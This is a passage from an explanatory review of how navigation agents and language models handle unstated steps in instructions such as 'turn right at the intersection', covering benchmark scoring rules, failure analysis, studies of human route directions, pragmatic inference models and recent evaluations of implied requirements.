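Both scores are designed to penalise small deviations only lightly. Jain and colleagues wanted a path that runs close to the planned one to lose only a little. This suits a robot that walks slightly left of the centre of a corridor, but it makes a parallel sidewalk look like a minor deviation. An older score, success weighted by edit distance, compares the robot's moves with the planned ones and counts each as either the same or different. Ilharco and colleagues criticised it for penalising a near miss as heavily as a large error. That heavy penalty is useful when the robot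 misses a crossing. The robot on the wrong sidewalk would score only 0.38, even with a 25-metre radius.

Ilharco and colleagues also tested how well the scores match human preferences. Nine people ranked drawings of paths by which they would prefer a robot to take if they had told it to follow a given route. nDTW agreed with the rankings better than CLS did in 162 of the 208 comparisons that were not ties. But the raters saw lines on a random grid, without streets or verbal instructions. The result shows that nDTW matches people's idea of similar paths, and two paths on opposite sides of a street look very similar.

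All these path scores use positions and ignore headings. A robot that reports completion at the near corner without rotating therefore gets the same CLS and nDTW as one that rotates first, even though rotating is the only part of the turn that a literal reader gets right.

An agent may score low because its directions were bad. Shami and colleagues therefore wanted to use an agent's scores to judge the directions it followed. They asked people to rate 100 sets of directions as navigable or not and compared the ratings with the agent's scores. The correlation was 0.29 for success and −0.31 for the final distance from the goal, and for oracle success it was too weak to distinguish from chance. Even the strongest of these accounts for only about a tenth of the variation, so an agent's failure is weak evidence that the directions left out too much.

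### How one wrong turn costs the rest of the route

Ending a run at the first false claim makes the chance of completing each subtask depend on all the earlier ones. If a robot has a chance p1 of completing the first subtask, p2 of completing the second once it gets there, and so on, its expected subtask success over N subtasks is:

( p1 + p1·p2 + p1·p2·p3 + … ) / N

A robot that always misreads turns but completes every other kind of subtask 90% of the time has an expected score of (0.9 + 0.81 + 0 + 0)/4, or 43%, on the four-subtask route. If it were as good at turns as at everything else, it would score 77%. The misreading lowers the expected score by 35 percentage points, although turns are only a quarter of the subtasks, and lowers the success rate from 66% to zero.

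A tester could instead place the robot at the start of the next subtask after each failure. The same robot would then score 68%, compared with 90% if it could turn, a loss of 22.5 points. On a route with two turns and six subtasks, a robot that misreads every turn but makes no other mistakes would score 33% under the strict rule and 67% with resets. Both rules are valid, but a reader who doesn't know which one applies can't tell whether a low score comes from one weakness or many.

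Shami and colleagues used a looser rule. Their agent decides when it has finished each part of the directions, and the program moves on without checking. The run ends when the agent has marked every part as finished, after 100 steps, or after 15 retries on a single part. Under this rule, an agent that misreads a turn attempts the remaining parts from the wrong place. It may recover, or it may fail at instructions it would have followed correctly from the right place.

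The strict rule clearly identifies the first mistake but provides very little data on anything late in a route. Resets would allow a fair test of every turn in the test set, including those the robot would never have reached alone.

### Scoring each kind of instruction separately

Another solution is to score each kind of instruction separately. *Sub-Instruction Aware Vision-and-Language Navigation* (2020) splits indoor directions into short pieces, groups similar ones and uses nDTW to measure how closely the agent's path matches the correct path in each group. The agent did fifth best of 97 groups on "Turn right at the entry", with an average nDTW of 0.65, though that group had only ten examples. It did worst on "walk past the sink, fridge, oven", with an average of 0.43.

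*Navigating the Nuances* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tests agents on 1,787 short indoor instructions in five categories: changes of direction, stairs, landmarks, rooms and counting. Results on this set differed greatly from the usual overall scores. ScaleVLN, a model trained for navigation, reached the goal in 81% of runs on a standard benchmark but followed only 73% of the direction changes. NavGPT4v, a zero-shot agent that uses GPT-4 with images, reached the goal in only 41% of the standard runs but followed 93% of the direction changes, close to the human score of 96%. NavGPT4v was tested on a sample of only about 130 instructions across all categories, so its small gap to humans may not mean much.

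The scoring rule tests whether an agent can tell right from left, not whether it knows where a turn ends, so this result doesn't establish that VLMs had already mastered turns in 2024. The instructions took the form "turn right, then walk straight", and an agent passed if its first move went anywhere within a 120-degree arc on the correct side. At a street corner, a robot that rotated and set off along the near sidewalk would pass, but one that correctly crossed the street before turning right would fail because its first move would be straight ahead. The rule works for the junctions that Wang, Wu and colleagues chose, where the paths diverge clearly and the instruction mentions the walking.

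Their room category comes closer to testing partial execution. To pass "go into the bedroom", the agent has to stop inside the room's boundaries, whereas a 3-metre success radius would often also pass an agent that stopped in the doorway. NavGPT4v passed 56% of the room instructions, compared with 90% for humans, and Wang, Wu and colleagues found that it tended to stop outside as soon as it saw the room. In one run, the model picked a spot it described as "inside the bedroom or very close to it", moved there and declared itself finished while it was still outside the room.

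The same kind of check would work for turns. A program could test whether the robot is on the correct sidewalk and facing the right way, instead of measuring its distance to the far corner. A robot on the wrong side of a narrow street would then fail even if it was only 6 metres from the target.

### Sorting failures by cause

To find out why runs fail, a person or a model has to go through the camera images, the agent's written reasoning and its actions for each failed run, then pick a cause from a list. The result depends heavily on which causes are on the list.

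Zhuang and colleagues' table of failures includes "stopped too early" as an option for reaching the destination but not for turning. A robot might understand that it has to cross but mistake the near corner for the far one, turn there, and report that it has finished. The closest available label is probably the misinterpreted turn, so an error of perception would be recorded as a misreading of the instruction.

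The shares for each subtask also add up to 100%, and there is no row for other causes. Either every failure fitted one of the listed descriptions, or Zhuang and colleagues left out the ones that did not.

It would be safer to record the behaviour first and the cause separately. Anyone can check in the log that an agent "rotated once, then claimed completion", but "misinterpreted the turning pattern" is a theory about why that happened.

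A model can do the sorting much faster than people, but it needs checking too. *Sleep Walk* (Rawal, Ravva and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5-mini to judge paths that VLMs had planned through 2,472 generated scenes, each with easy, medium and hard instructions. The judge gives each path four marks from 1 to 5, for starting in the right place, reaching a suitable end point, avoiding obstacles, and taking a direct route. Separate marks are more informative than a single success score because a path can go through a table and still end in the right place.

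GPT-5-mini, the judge, was also one of the three models under test, so it marked its own work, which makes a comparison with human marks especially important. Rawal and colleagues divide each mark by 5, so even the worst path gets 0.2 instead of 0. The judge sees the path only as a line on an overhead picture. Turning on the spot leaves no line, so the judge could not distinguish a robot that turned at the corner from one that just stopped there.

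Readers need to know how many failures were sorted, whoever sorted them. A researcher would need roughly 95 turning failures to estimate the share with a given cause to within about 10 percentage points. If only 7 in every 77 failures happen at a turn, as the smallest possible counts suggest, collecting 95 would take more than a thousand failed runs. It would be much quicker to start the robot at the intersection.

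Readers also need to know whether two people sorting the same runs would agree. Some agreement is due to luck. Two people who assigned the three turning labels at random, in the published proportions, would agree 39% of the time. Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic, corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the two agreed on five runs out of seven, or 71%, kappa would be only 0.53, about halfway between chance and perfect agreement.

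A list of the actions before each false claim would be the most useful addition. The table shows some possible runs for the worked example, all starting at the near corner and facing north. Each run has a success score of 0 and subtask success of 2/4.

| Actions before the false claim | Final position and heading | Distance progress |
|---|---|---|
| None | Near corner, north | 38% |
| Rotate left | Near corner, west | 38% |
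| Rotate right | Near corner, east | 38% |
| Rotate right, four steps forward | 20 m along the near sidewalk, east | 42% |
| Four steps forward | Far corner, north | 42% |

Only the third row shows the literal reading of "turn right". The robot in the last row skips the part that the instruction stated and does the part it left out, yet it gets the same score as a robot that walked down the wrong side of the street.

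## How can a listener recover the steps that a speaker leaves out?

People who give directions often leave out steps, but their listeners usually arrive anyway. Psychologists have studied which steps speakers omit, and computer scientists have built programs that try to infer them.

### What people leave out

For *Pictorial and Verbal Tools for Conveying Routes*, Tversky and Lee (1999) stopped passers-by near a campus dormitory and asked the way to a fast-food restaurant. Some sketched a map and others wrote directions. The maps contained everything a traveller needed, but 75% of the written directions lacked a start or end point, and 45% lacked a piece of the path.

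Two rules restored nearly all of the missing information. Under the rule of continuity, a missing start point is the same as the previous end point. Under the rule of forward progression, two changes of direction in a row imply a walk between them, so "Turn left at X Street. Turn right at Y Street" includes walking down X Street to Y Street. With these rules, 86% of the directions were complete.

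A robot can't infer the street crossing from either rule. Forward progression restores the walk between two turns, but the crossing is part of a single turn. A listener also needs both instructions to apply forward progression, and the agents in Zhuang and colleagues' benchmark saw only one at a time. Directions like these also describe whole streets, so a traveller on either sidewalk is following them correctly.

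People are especially likely to skip a step when the surroundings leave little choice. In *Elements of Good Route Directions in Familiar and Unfamiliar Environments*, Lovelace, Hegarty and Montello (1999) asked 31 first-year students to write directions for a campus route they knew and for one they had just walked for the first time. Even on the familiar route, the students mentioned only 64% of the turns and 75% of the straight segments. On the new route, they rarely mentioned turns where walls or bushes left only one way to go. Dale, Geldof and Prost (2003) compared human directions with those from automated systems and found that people often omit steps they consider unimportant or obvious.

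A listener can infer an obvious step from the layout. But no wall forces a robot to cross the road at a street corner, so a speaker who omits the crossing may think it unimportant rather than obvious. A pedestrian who takes the correct street on the wrong sidewalk can cross later, and the speaker has little reason to care where. Where the agent crosses does matter in SimWorld-MMNav, because each turn ends at a particular waypoint.

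Short directions can work well. In *The production of route directions*, Daniel and Denis (2004) asked students to give directions as concisely as possible. The students mainly cut descriptive details and landmarks with no action attached, and they were more likely to keep landmarks at points where the traveller had to decide whether to change direction. In *Spatial discourse and navigation*, Pazzaglia and Cornoldi (1999), working with Michel Denis, gave people who did not know Venice directions containing only what judges had considered necessary and sufficient. These worked about as well as full directions that other judges had rated as good.

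Some omissions are mistakes, however. The students in Lovelace and colleagues' study had walked the new route only once, and those who made more errors when retracing another route tended to write worse directions. A listener who assumes every omission is deliberate will sometimes trust a speaker who has forgotten a step.

### MARCO, a program that inferred missing steps

In *Walk the Talk*, MacMahon, Stankiewicz and Kuipers (2006) measured how much worse a listener follows directions when it does only what the words state. They built MARCO, a program that followed written directions through simulated corridors, then tested versions that could not infer unstated steps.

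MARCO has four basic actions. Turn rotates it on the spot, Travel moves it along a path, Verify compares its view with a description, and Declare-goal ends the run. These are the same four things a robot has to do to turn right across a street. MARCO processes an instruction as follows:

1. A parser splits the sentence into a verb and the phrases that belong to it.
2. A second module reduces this to a table of meanings, using a dictionary database to identify the sense of each word.
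3. A third module converts the table into actions with conditions attached.
4. During the run, the program checks each condition against the view. If a condition doesn't hold, the program plans extra actions to make it hold.

For example, "At the corner, turn left" becomes:

Turn( direction = Left, precondition = Travel( until = Corner( distance = 0 ) ) )

An instruction to turn left at the corner doesn't mention walking, but MARCO treats "at the corner" as a condition it may have to walk to meet. If necessary, it walks to the corner before rotating left.

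MARCO can also infer steps from what an action needs. The instruction "take the blue path to the chair" can require one action or six, depending on where MARCO starts. To follow it, MARCO has to be facing along the blue path. If the path runs off to one side, it rotates first. If the path is further away, it walks there and then rotates. If it can't tell which way the chair is, it looks in one direction and then, if necessary, the other.

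MacMahon and colleagues had six people learn their way around three virtual environments and then write directions from memory. They wrote 786 texts, and 682 remained after practice routes, duplicates and blanks were removed. Another 36 people followed the directions and rated them from 1 to 6, with six people trying each text. MARCO followed each text four times, facing a different direction at the start each time. A run succeeded if the follower stopped at the intended destination. The table shows success rates for all the texts and for four bands of average rating.

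| Follower | All texts | 1 to 2.5 | 2.5 to 3.5 | 3.5 to 5 | 5 to 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 69% | 33% | 46% | 75% | 85% |
| Full MARCO | 61% | 16% | 36% | 64% | 84% |
| MARCO without inferred walking | 42% | 0% | 12% | 46% | 66% |
| MARCO without inferred rotations | 32% | 2% | 11% | 32% | 52% |
| MARCO with explicit actions only | 28% | 1% | 7% | 30% | 46% |

When MARCO could not infer unstated steps, its success rate fell from 61% to 28%, so more than half of its successes depended on those inferences. Its success rate was higher on the best-rated directions, but it still fell from 84% to 46% without inference.

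A robot that rotates at the corner but doesn't walk is most like the version without inferred walking, which lost 19 percentage points. The version without inferred rotations lost more, 29 points. This may be partly because MARCO followed each text from four different starting directions, so it often had to rotate before it could follow the first instruction. The version without either ability lost 33 points, less than the sum of the separate losses, because many routes needed both.

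MacMahon and colleagues made the task easier by giving MARCO sentence structures that a person had checked and lists of visible objects instead of images. The figures are therefore weak evidence of how well a complete robot would have done. In an earlier project they describe, a robot driving around a model town reached the destination on 63% of routes when people translated the directions for it, but only 14% of the automatic translations would have led it there. The simplifications are still useful for measuring inference, because all the versions of MARCO received the same sentence structures and object lists, so the differences between their results come from inference.

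MARCO's rule for corners would probably not get it across the street. An intersection in its corridors is a single location, but a street intersection has four corners. If the near corner counts as being "at the intersection", the condition is already met and MARCO only has to rotate. It would also need a condition on the result, which its notation allows. For example, "Turn to face the green hallway" becomes a rotation that ends when a green hallway is ahead. The expected view in SimWorld-MMNav could serve as such a condition, but only if the agent could distinguish the views from the two corners.

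### Working out why the speaker chose those words

Unlike MARCO's rules, the rational speech act model compares an instruction with other things the speaker could have said, and it calculates how likely each possible meaning is. It expresses mathematically Grice's idea that a listener can work out what a cooperative speaker means. According to *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework* (2021), Frank and Goodman first used the model in 2012 to study how people pick out an object with a single word.

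Let u be an utterance and w an action the speaker might want. The model has three parts:

L0(w | u) = 1/k if u fits w, and 0 otherwise

S1(u | w) ∝ exp( α · ( log L0(w | u) − cost(u) ) )

L1(w | u) ∝ P(w) · S1(u | w)

L0 is a literal listener, who divides probability equally among the k actions that fit the words. S1 is a speaker who prefers words that would lead L0 to the right action and that take less effort to say, so long phrases, for example, are less likely. The number α, often called rationality, controls how consistently the speaker picks the best option. L1 is the pragmatic listener, who combines the prior P(w), the probability of each action before the speaker says anything, with the probability that the speaker would choose those words for that action. The symbol ∝ means that the results are scaled to add up to 1.

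Suppose a robot at the near corner is choosing between rotating only (R) and crossing then rotating (C). "Turn right at the intersection" fits both actions, "rotate on the spot" fits only R, and a longer phrase, such as "walk over the crosswalk to the far corner, then turn right", fits only C. The longer phrase has a cost of 1, and the other two have a cost of 0. With α set to 1, each phrase's score is its L0 value multiplied by e^(−cost). *An Incremental Iterated Response Model of Pragmatics* (2018) uses a speaker of the same form.

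For a speaker who wants R, "turn right at the intersection" scores 0.5 and "rotate on the spot" scores 1. For a speaker who wants C, "turn right at the intersection" scores 0.5 and the longer phrase scores 0.37. Scaling each pair to add up to 1 gives the probability that the speaker chooses each phrase.

| What the speaker says | If the speaker wants R | If the speaker wants C |
|---|---|---|
| "Turn right at the intersection" | 0.333 | 0.576 |
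| "Rotate on the spot" | 0.667 | 0 |
| The longer phrase | 0 | 0.424 |

If both actions were equally likely beforehand, the pragmatic listener's probability for C is 0.576 / (0.576 + 0.333), or 0.63. The listener favours crossing because a speaker who wanted only a rotation could easily have said so.

Now suppose the listener knows that people who describe routes usually want the traveller to end up across the street, and starts with a probability of 0.9 for C. The result is:

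(0.9 × 0.576) / (0.9 × 0.576 + 0.1 × 0.333) = 0.94

The listener recovers the missing step mainly by knowing what route-givers want. That knowledge alone makes C nine times as likely as R, while the speaker's choice of words multiplies the ratio by only about 1.7. A robot with that knowledge would usually cross even if it never considered what else the speaker could have said.

This balance depends on α and on the penalty for the longer phrase. If the longer phrase carried no penalty, the wording would not be evidence for either action, and equal priors would give 0.5. If α were 4, equal priors would give 0.93. But then a speaker who wants one rotation would say "turn right at the intersection" only 6% of the time, and people who forget steps and write directions from memory probably do not choose their words that carefully.

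This model also uses "literal" differently from Zhuang and colleagues. Its literal listener gives R and C equal probability, whereas the literal reading they describe always picks R. If the robot treats both actions as consistent with the words but gives R a much higher probability, more information about what route-givers want could correct the error. If it interprets "turn right" as only a rotation, C has zero probability whatever the prior, because under that interpretation a speaker who wanted C would never use those words.

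In *Pragmatic Language Interpretation as Probabilistic Inference*, Goodman and Frank discuss extensions of the model in which the listener also reasons about the speaker's goals and use of words. Such a listener could consider both senses of "turn" and use the context to decide between them.

### Ranking possible routes

A real route has too many possible interpretations for a navigation program to list them all. Fried, Andreas and Klein (2017), in *Unified Pragmatic Models for Generating and Following Instructions*, trained one neural network to follow directions and another to write them. The first network proposes several action sequences, and the program then checks how likely the second network would be to produce the given directions for each sequence. They tested this partly on the directions collected by MacMahon and colleagues. Across all their tests, the check improved accuracy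 in most settings, by up to 10 percentage points.

Thinking about the speaker can remove steps as well as add them. In one example, the directions say to walk along a blue carpet and "pass two objects". The ordinary follower passes both objects but keeps going and ends up in the wrong place. The pragmatic follower stops sooner, because a person describing the longer path would probably have said "go to the sofa".

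Fried, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *Speaker-Follower Models for Vision-and-Language Navigation*, extended the method to photographs of real buildings. Their follower proposes up to 40 routes that end in different places or with different headings. The program chooses the route r with the highest value of:

P_S(d | r)^λ · P_F(r | d)^(1−λ)

Here d is the description, P_S is the probability that the speaker network would write it for that route, and P_F is the probability that the follower would choose the route. With λ set to 0.95, the choice depended almost entirely on the speaker network.

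In buildings the networks had not seen, the follower alone reached the goal in 24.6% of runs. Searching through several routes and choosing the one the follower scored highest raised this to 30.5%, and using the speaker network to help choose raised it to 39.3%. In one case, the agent had been directed to stop in front of a bed, but without the speaker network it went through the wrong door and stopped at a table that looked like a bed.

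The speaker network mostly ranks routes that the follower has already found. If the follower proposed both stopping at the near corner and crossing the street, the speaker network could choose between them, but it could not add the crossing if every proposed route stopped short. It would also need training examples in which people's words depended on the side of the street, which people may rarely mention.

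Comparing routes also requires knowing what lies along them, and a robot on a real street can't walk every candidate route before choosing one. When Fried, Hu and colleagues changed the search for a competition so that an agent could physically carry it out, the average distance the agent covered rose from about 12 metres to 1,257.

### Planning from the speaker's goal

A listener can also work out what the speaker is trying to achieve and then plan how to get there. The first step is called inverse planning, because the listener reasons backwards from the speaker's words and actions to the goal behind them. In *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024), the listener is a computer assistant that helps a person with tasks such as collecting gems from a maze.

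The assistant assumes that the person has a plan for both of them and mentions only a few important actions from it. It works out a plan for each possible goal and uses a language model to estimate how likely the person would be to give that instruction under that plan. It also considers the person's actions so far. It then chooses the action with the lowest expected cost across all the goals that are still plausible.

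If a person asks "Can you pass me the red key?" when there are several red keys, a literal assistant might pick up any of them, while a pragmatic assistant picks the one that fits what the person seems to be doing. In a simulated home, a person puts three plates on the table and asks for forks and knives without saying how many. The pragmatic assistant can infer the number from the plates. In both settings, it inferred goals more accurately and gave more useful help than GPT-4V or a literal instruction follower.

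An earlier version of the model, described in *Inferring the Goals of Communicating Agents from Actions and Instructions* (Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2023), is more relevant to walking. It assumes that speakers leave out ordinary movement and mention only important actions, such as unlocking a door. Someone who says "unlock the blue door" doesn't need to add that the assistant must walk to it. The model's guesses about the goal had a correlation of 0.96 with those of people who watched the same scenes and read the same instructions.

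The same reasoning could handle a street corner. The speaker mentions only the turn, and the robot gets the rest from its plan to reach the destination. That plan includes a crossing only if the destination is on the far side of the new street, whereas a rule that always adds a crossing would add one even when the destination is on the near side.

To recover the missing steps, the robot needs some idea of the destination and the layout. The assistants in these experiments chose from a fixed set of goals and knew the state of their surroundings, but an agent in SimWorld-MMNav has no map and receives the description of the destination only after the turn.

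Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also warn that an assistant that has not moved yet might treat its own inaction as part of the person's plan and conclude that the person does not need help. Their model avoids this by not using the assistant's own actions as evidence of what the person wants. A robot at a corner could make a similar mistake if it rotated once and then took its own rotation as a sign that the speaker wanted only a rotation.

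### When a single rotation is correct

Filling in steps can also be a mistake. An operator who steers a robot by remote control, one movement at a time, may say "turn right" at an intersection and want the robot only to rotate. If the robot crosses the road first, it could move into the path of a car.

The rational speech act model can represent this with a different prior. If the prior probability of crossing is 0.1 in this setting, hearing "turn right at the intersection" raises it to only 0.16. The robot should therefore rotate and wait, although the words and the reasoning are the same as before.

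In SimWorld-MMNav, the evidence favours reading "turn right" as the longer manoeuvre, because an operator who wanted a single rotation would have little reason to add the prompt's warning about turning once or a picture of where the turn should end. A model that has never seen the benchmark might still reasonably guess that the phrase refers to the rotation action, since that action and the single instructions make the task look a little like remote control.

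When the context leaves the speaker's intention unclear, the robot should consider how bad each mistake would be. Suppose failing to cross when the speaker wanted it to has a penalty of 1, crossing when the speaker did not want it to has a penalty of 5 because of the traffic, and asking a question has a penalty of 0.5. These numbers are invented, but they show how the best choice changes with the probability that the speaker wants the robot to cross.

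| Prior for crossing | Probability after the instruction | Expected cost of crossing | Expected cost of rotating only | Cost of asking | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.16 | 4.19 | 0.16 | 0.5 | Rotate only |
| 0.5 | 0.63 | 1.83 | 0.63 | 0.5 | Ask |
| 0.9 | 0.94 | 0.30 | 0.94 | 0.5 | Cross, then rotate |

In the middle row, crossing is the more likely meaning but also the riskiest choice. A robot that always acted on the more likely meaning would step into the road despite a more than one-in-three chance of being wrong. It would be better to ask a short question, such as "This side or the far side?"

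The robot can ask only if its designers allow it to. In Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' model, the person can speak but the assistant can't, and the SimWorld-MMNav prompt has no action for asking a question, though the agent can still look around. MARCO made exploratory turns to find out where a path or a chair was before committing itself. A robot at the near corner can rotate, compare what it sees with the expected view, and rotate back if they don't match. This takes two actions, whereas a wrong completion claim ends the run.

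## Do language models infer what an instruction leaves unsaid?

A model that rotates once at a street corner may be bad at inferring unstated meaning in general, or it may manage this in conversation and fail only when it has to act. Models have trouble with tests of inference in both conversation and action, even when the tests are text-only and there are no camera images to misread.

### Unstated meaning in conversation

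For several years, researchers have tested language models on implicature, Grice's term for what a speaker conveys without saying it. Ruis and colleagues reported in *The Goldilocks of Pragmatic Understanding* (2022) that a model's grasp of implicature depends on how its developers fine-tuned it.

Newer models do well on the more regular kinds of implied meaning. A listener who hears "some of the guests left" usually concludes that not all of them did, which linguists call a scalar implicature. In *Evaluating Communicative Belief Updates in Large Language Models via Implicature Recognition* (2026), Gemma 3 27B recognised every scalar implicature, as people did. Conversational implicatures, which depend more on the situation, were harder. People reached 91% accuracy on invented examples and 78% on naturally occurring ones, while the best models reached 81% and 60%. All but one of the models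 did worse than random guessing on the naturally occurring examples.

Models may have reached some of the correct answers without using the speaker's words. In a separate experiment in the same study, models already had strong expectations about what was true, especially for scalar implicatures. This matters less for a robot than for a theory of language because, as in the rational speech act example, the right expectations about routes can be enough to get the robot across the street.

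*DRInQ* (2026) tests models on questions that imply a comment, such as rhetorical questions and insults. Most of the twelve models scored around 60%, compared with 89% for people, and reasoning models did better than chat models from the same families. GPT-4o wrote the test material, and some of its implied comments depended on assumptions that human listeners don't usually make, so models can read too much into a remark as well as too little.

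All these tests use questions about what someone meant, which give the model a hint that there is something to work out, whereas a person who says "turn right" gives no such hint.

### Requests to a phone

*Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) tested whether models notice unstated requirements while carrying out a request. The agents operate a simulated iPhone in 205 scenarios across four categories.

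| Category | Scenarios | Example of a request | What the user leaves unsaid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit reasoning | 70 | Turn on Do Not Disturb during a medical appointment | Emergency contacts may still need to get through |
| Catastrophic risk | 56 | Delete old documents to free up space | Keep active projects and files without a backup |
| Privacy and security | 46 | Forward an email thread to a new vendor | Remove internal comments about pricing first |
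| Accessibility | 33 | Set up video calling for a user with impaired vision | Turn on larger text, high contrast and voice guidance |

Each scenario is defined in a text file that lists the apps and settings, their current state, the available actions and some rules hidden from the agent. Claude Opus 4.5 simulates the phone, applying the rules and returning the result of each action. The agent sees the request and a description of the apps and settings. It chooses one action at a time until it reports that the task is complete or reaches 50 steps. GPT-5.2 then checks the log against a list of requirements, usually three to five, and the agent passes only if it has met them all.

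In one scenario, a user wants to share a colleague's AirPods, one each, to listen to a podcast. An agent that follows the request literally connects the AirPods and stops. Each listener then hears one stereo channel, and an old balance setting makes the right side much louder. A helpful agent would also switch to mono, centre the balance and restart the podcast, which pauses when the mono setting changes. The literal agent meets two of the four requirements. In a run that Sirdeshmukh and Wetter publish, the agent took all the necessary steps in eight actions.

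The table shows the results for all sixteen models.

| Model | Scenarios passed (%) | Requirements met (%) | Implicit reasoning scenarios passed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-pro | 48.3 | 72.7 | 51.4 |
| GPT-5 | 44.9 | 71.4 | 41.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 39.5 | 68.0 | 30.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 38.5 | 67.3 | 45.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.7 | 62.3 | 24.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 30.2 | 59.8 | 32.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 28.3 | 59.8 | 25.7 |
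| DeepSeek V3.1 | 27.3 | 58.4 | 31.4 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 22.4 | 51.4 | 17.1 |
| GPT-5.1 | 20.5 | 53.2 | 15.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 18.5 | 49.4 | 21.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 18.0 | 52.3 | 18.6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 16.1 | 52.8 | 18.6 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 11.2 | 43.4 | 12.9 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 9.8 | 44.5 | 11.4 |
| Gemma 3n E4B | 4.9 | 37.8 | 7.1 |

The models often met only some of a scenario's requirements. The percentage of requirements met was much higher than the percentage of scenarios passed for every model, partly because some requirements just restate the request. Missed requirements also tended to fall in the same scenarios. If GPT-5.2-pro had a 72.7% chance of meeting each requirement independently, it would pass 28% of scenarios with four requirements. It passed 48% of all scenarios, which suggests that it either met all of a scenario's requirements or missed several at once.

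These pass rates do not show how often models fail at everyday requests. A program revised each scenario until a model failed it, and Sirdeshmukh and Wetter kept only scenarios that at least one leading model failed and at least one passed. Two experts checked that users would reasonably expect the hidden requirements, but the main results include no human score. The tested models are also no longer the newest.

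Sirdeshmukh and Wetter examined 156 partly successful runs in which the agent could have found out what it needed to know. Some agents acted without checking the calendar or the current settings. Others changed a setting permanently when the user needed the change only temporarily, or turned on the main feature but not the settings it depended on. This last failure is the closest parallel to rotating at a corner without crossing. Poor vision cannot explain these failures, because the phone returns its state as text. More thinking raised the pass rates of GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 by only about 1.5 percentage points, and other models stayed the same or got slightly worse.

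### Working out a person's habits

An agent can fail to meet an unstated requirement because it doesn't infer the requirement or because it can't plan the actions. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring the Unspoken*, built the Preference-based Planning benchmark to separate these causes. Of its 290 household preferences, 75 concern the details of an action, such as filling a cup halfway, 135 concern how to handle things and where to put them, and 80 concern the order of tasks.

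The agent gets three demonstrations of a person's behaviour in a simulated home, without any explanation of what they show. It then receives a vague instruction, such as "prepare an apple", in a different scene. Xu and colleagues describe the task as two steps:

S* = the preference S that maximises P(S | D, I, E)

A* = the plan A that maximises P(A | I, S*, E)

D stands for the demonstrations, I for the instruction and E for the current surroundings. The agent first finds the preference that best explains the demonstrations and matters for this instruction, then finds the best plan given that preference.

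A plan's score is the number of actions someone would have to add, remove or replace to turn it into the correct one. Two models planned under three conditions: directly from the demonstrations, after stating the preference in words, and after receiving the correct preference. The table gives the average number of corrections for each model. Gemini 3.1 Pro watched videos, while GPT-5.5 read text logs of the objects and actions.

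| Condition | Gemini, handling and placement | Gemini, order | GPT-5.5, handling and placement | GPT-5.5, order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plans directly | 8.72 | 24.51 | 6.07 | 21.92 |
| States the preference first | 4.28 | 12.57 | 2.41 | 12.48 |
| Receives the correct preference | 0.16 | 10.24 | 0.14 | 9.77 |

From these results, Xu and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is pragmatic inference rather than generating actions. In a separate check, every language model did what the instruction literally asked more than 95% of the time, for example by handling the right object. Their errors came from missing how the person wanted it done. After demonstrations in which someone washed fruit before cutting it, Gemini often skipped the washing when it planned directly.

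The conclusion is well supported for handling and placement, where a model that knew the preference made almost no mistakes in a plan of about 16 actions. It is weaker for order, where the correct plans average 36 actions. Once a model had stated its own guess, replacing that guess with the right answer removed only about a fifth of the remaining error, and the rest came from planning. Planning should be less of an obstacle for a turn across a street, which takes about six actions.

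Part of the improvement came from asking the models to infer a preference. The prompt for direct planning never mentioned preferences, so the models had to infer what the demonstrations were for. When Xu and colleagues prompted them to infer the preference without writing it down, their plans also improved substantially. The models could already make some of these inferences but did not make them unprompted.

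These preferences differ from a street crossing because no one can know whether a particular person keeps eggs in the fridge or the pantry without seeing where they put them, whereas crossing the street is part of what anyone knows about walking. The test without demonstrations is a closer comparison, because models had to rely on common sense. GPT-5.5 still named 82% of the handling and placement preferences correctly, but only 19% of the preferences about order, which are often a matter of taste.

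### The television and the shelf

Literal reading can also make a robot do too much. In *From Language to Action*, Shaji, Huppertz and colleagues (2026) had four language models control a simulated household robot with an arm. The models received text descriptions of the rooms and chose from actions such as moving, grabbing and placing. One task's prompt was "Please put all the objects away into the shelf". The intended objects were a mug, a box and a cube, but many of the models also tried to pick up a large television.

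A person would understand "all the objects" to mean the things that belong on a shelf. The instruction leaves out this limit, rather than a step, and the listener has to supply it from knowledge of televisions and shelves. The models may have worked through the list of nearby objects from the robot's sensing tool, in which a television and a mug have similar entries.

The mistake did little harm because the simulator does not allow the robot to lift the television. Shaji and colleagues found that all four models still put the intended objects on the shelf. They report the mistake but do not count how often it happened. A score based only on the final positions of the mug, box and cube would not reflect the mistake.

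### Does training for exact instructions make models literal?

Some developers say their newer models follow instructions more literally. OpenAI's guide for programmers, *Using GPT-4.1*, says the company trained this model to follow instructions more literally than earlier ones, which guessed more freely at what users wanted. Anthropic's *Working with Claude Opus 4.7* says the model is likely to take instructions more literally than its predecessor. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 4.8* says the next version "does not infer requests you didn't make", particularly at settings where it puts less effort into a task.

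The timing doesn't fit well with the idea that this training also taught models to rotate once and stop. Most of the eight models that Zhuang and colleagues tested misread the turn instructions, though none of the eight was among those that the two companies describe as more literal. One of them, GPT-4o, came before GPT-4.1, and OpenAI places it among the models that guessed more freely.

The phone scenarios don't show a simple trend either. GPT-4.1 passed only 18.5% of them, which fits the hypothesis, but there is no GPT-4o score for comparison. GPT-5.2 did better than GPT-5.1, although OpenAI's *GPT-5.2 Prompting Guide* describes GPT-5.2 as adhering more strongly to instructions. These models differ in many other ways, so their scores cannot isolate the effect of training in exact instruction following. A proper test would take two copies of the same model, give one more of this training,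 and run both on the same turns.

*Understand the Implication* (2025) reports that models got better at recovering implied meaning after training on written reasoning about it.

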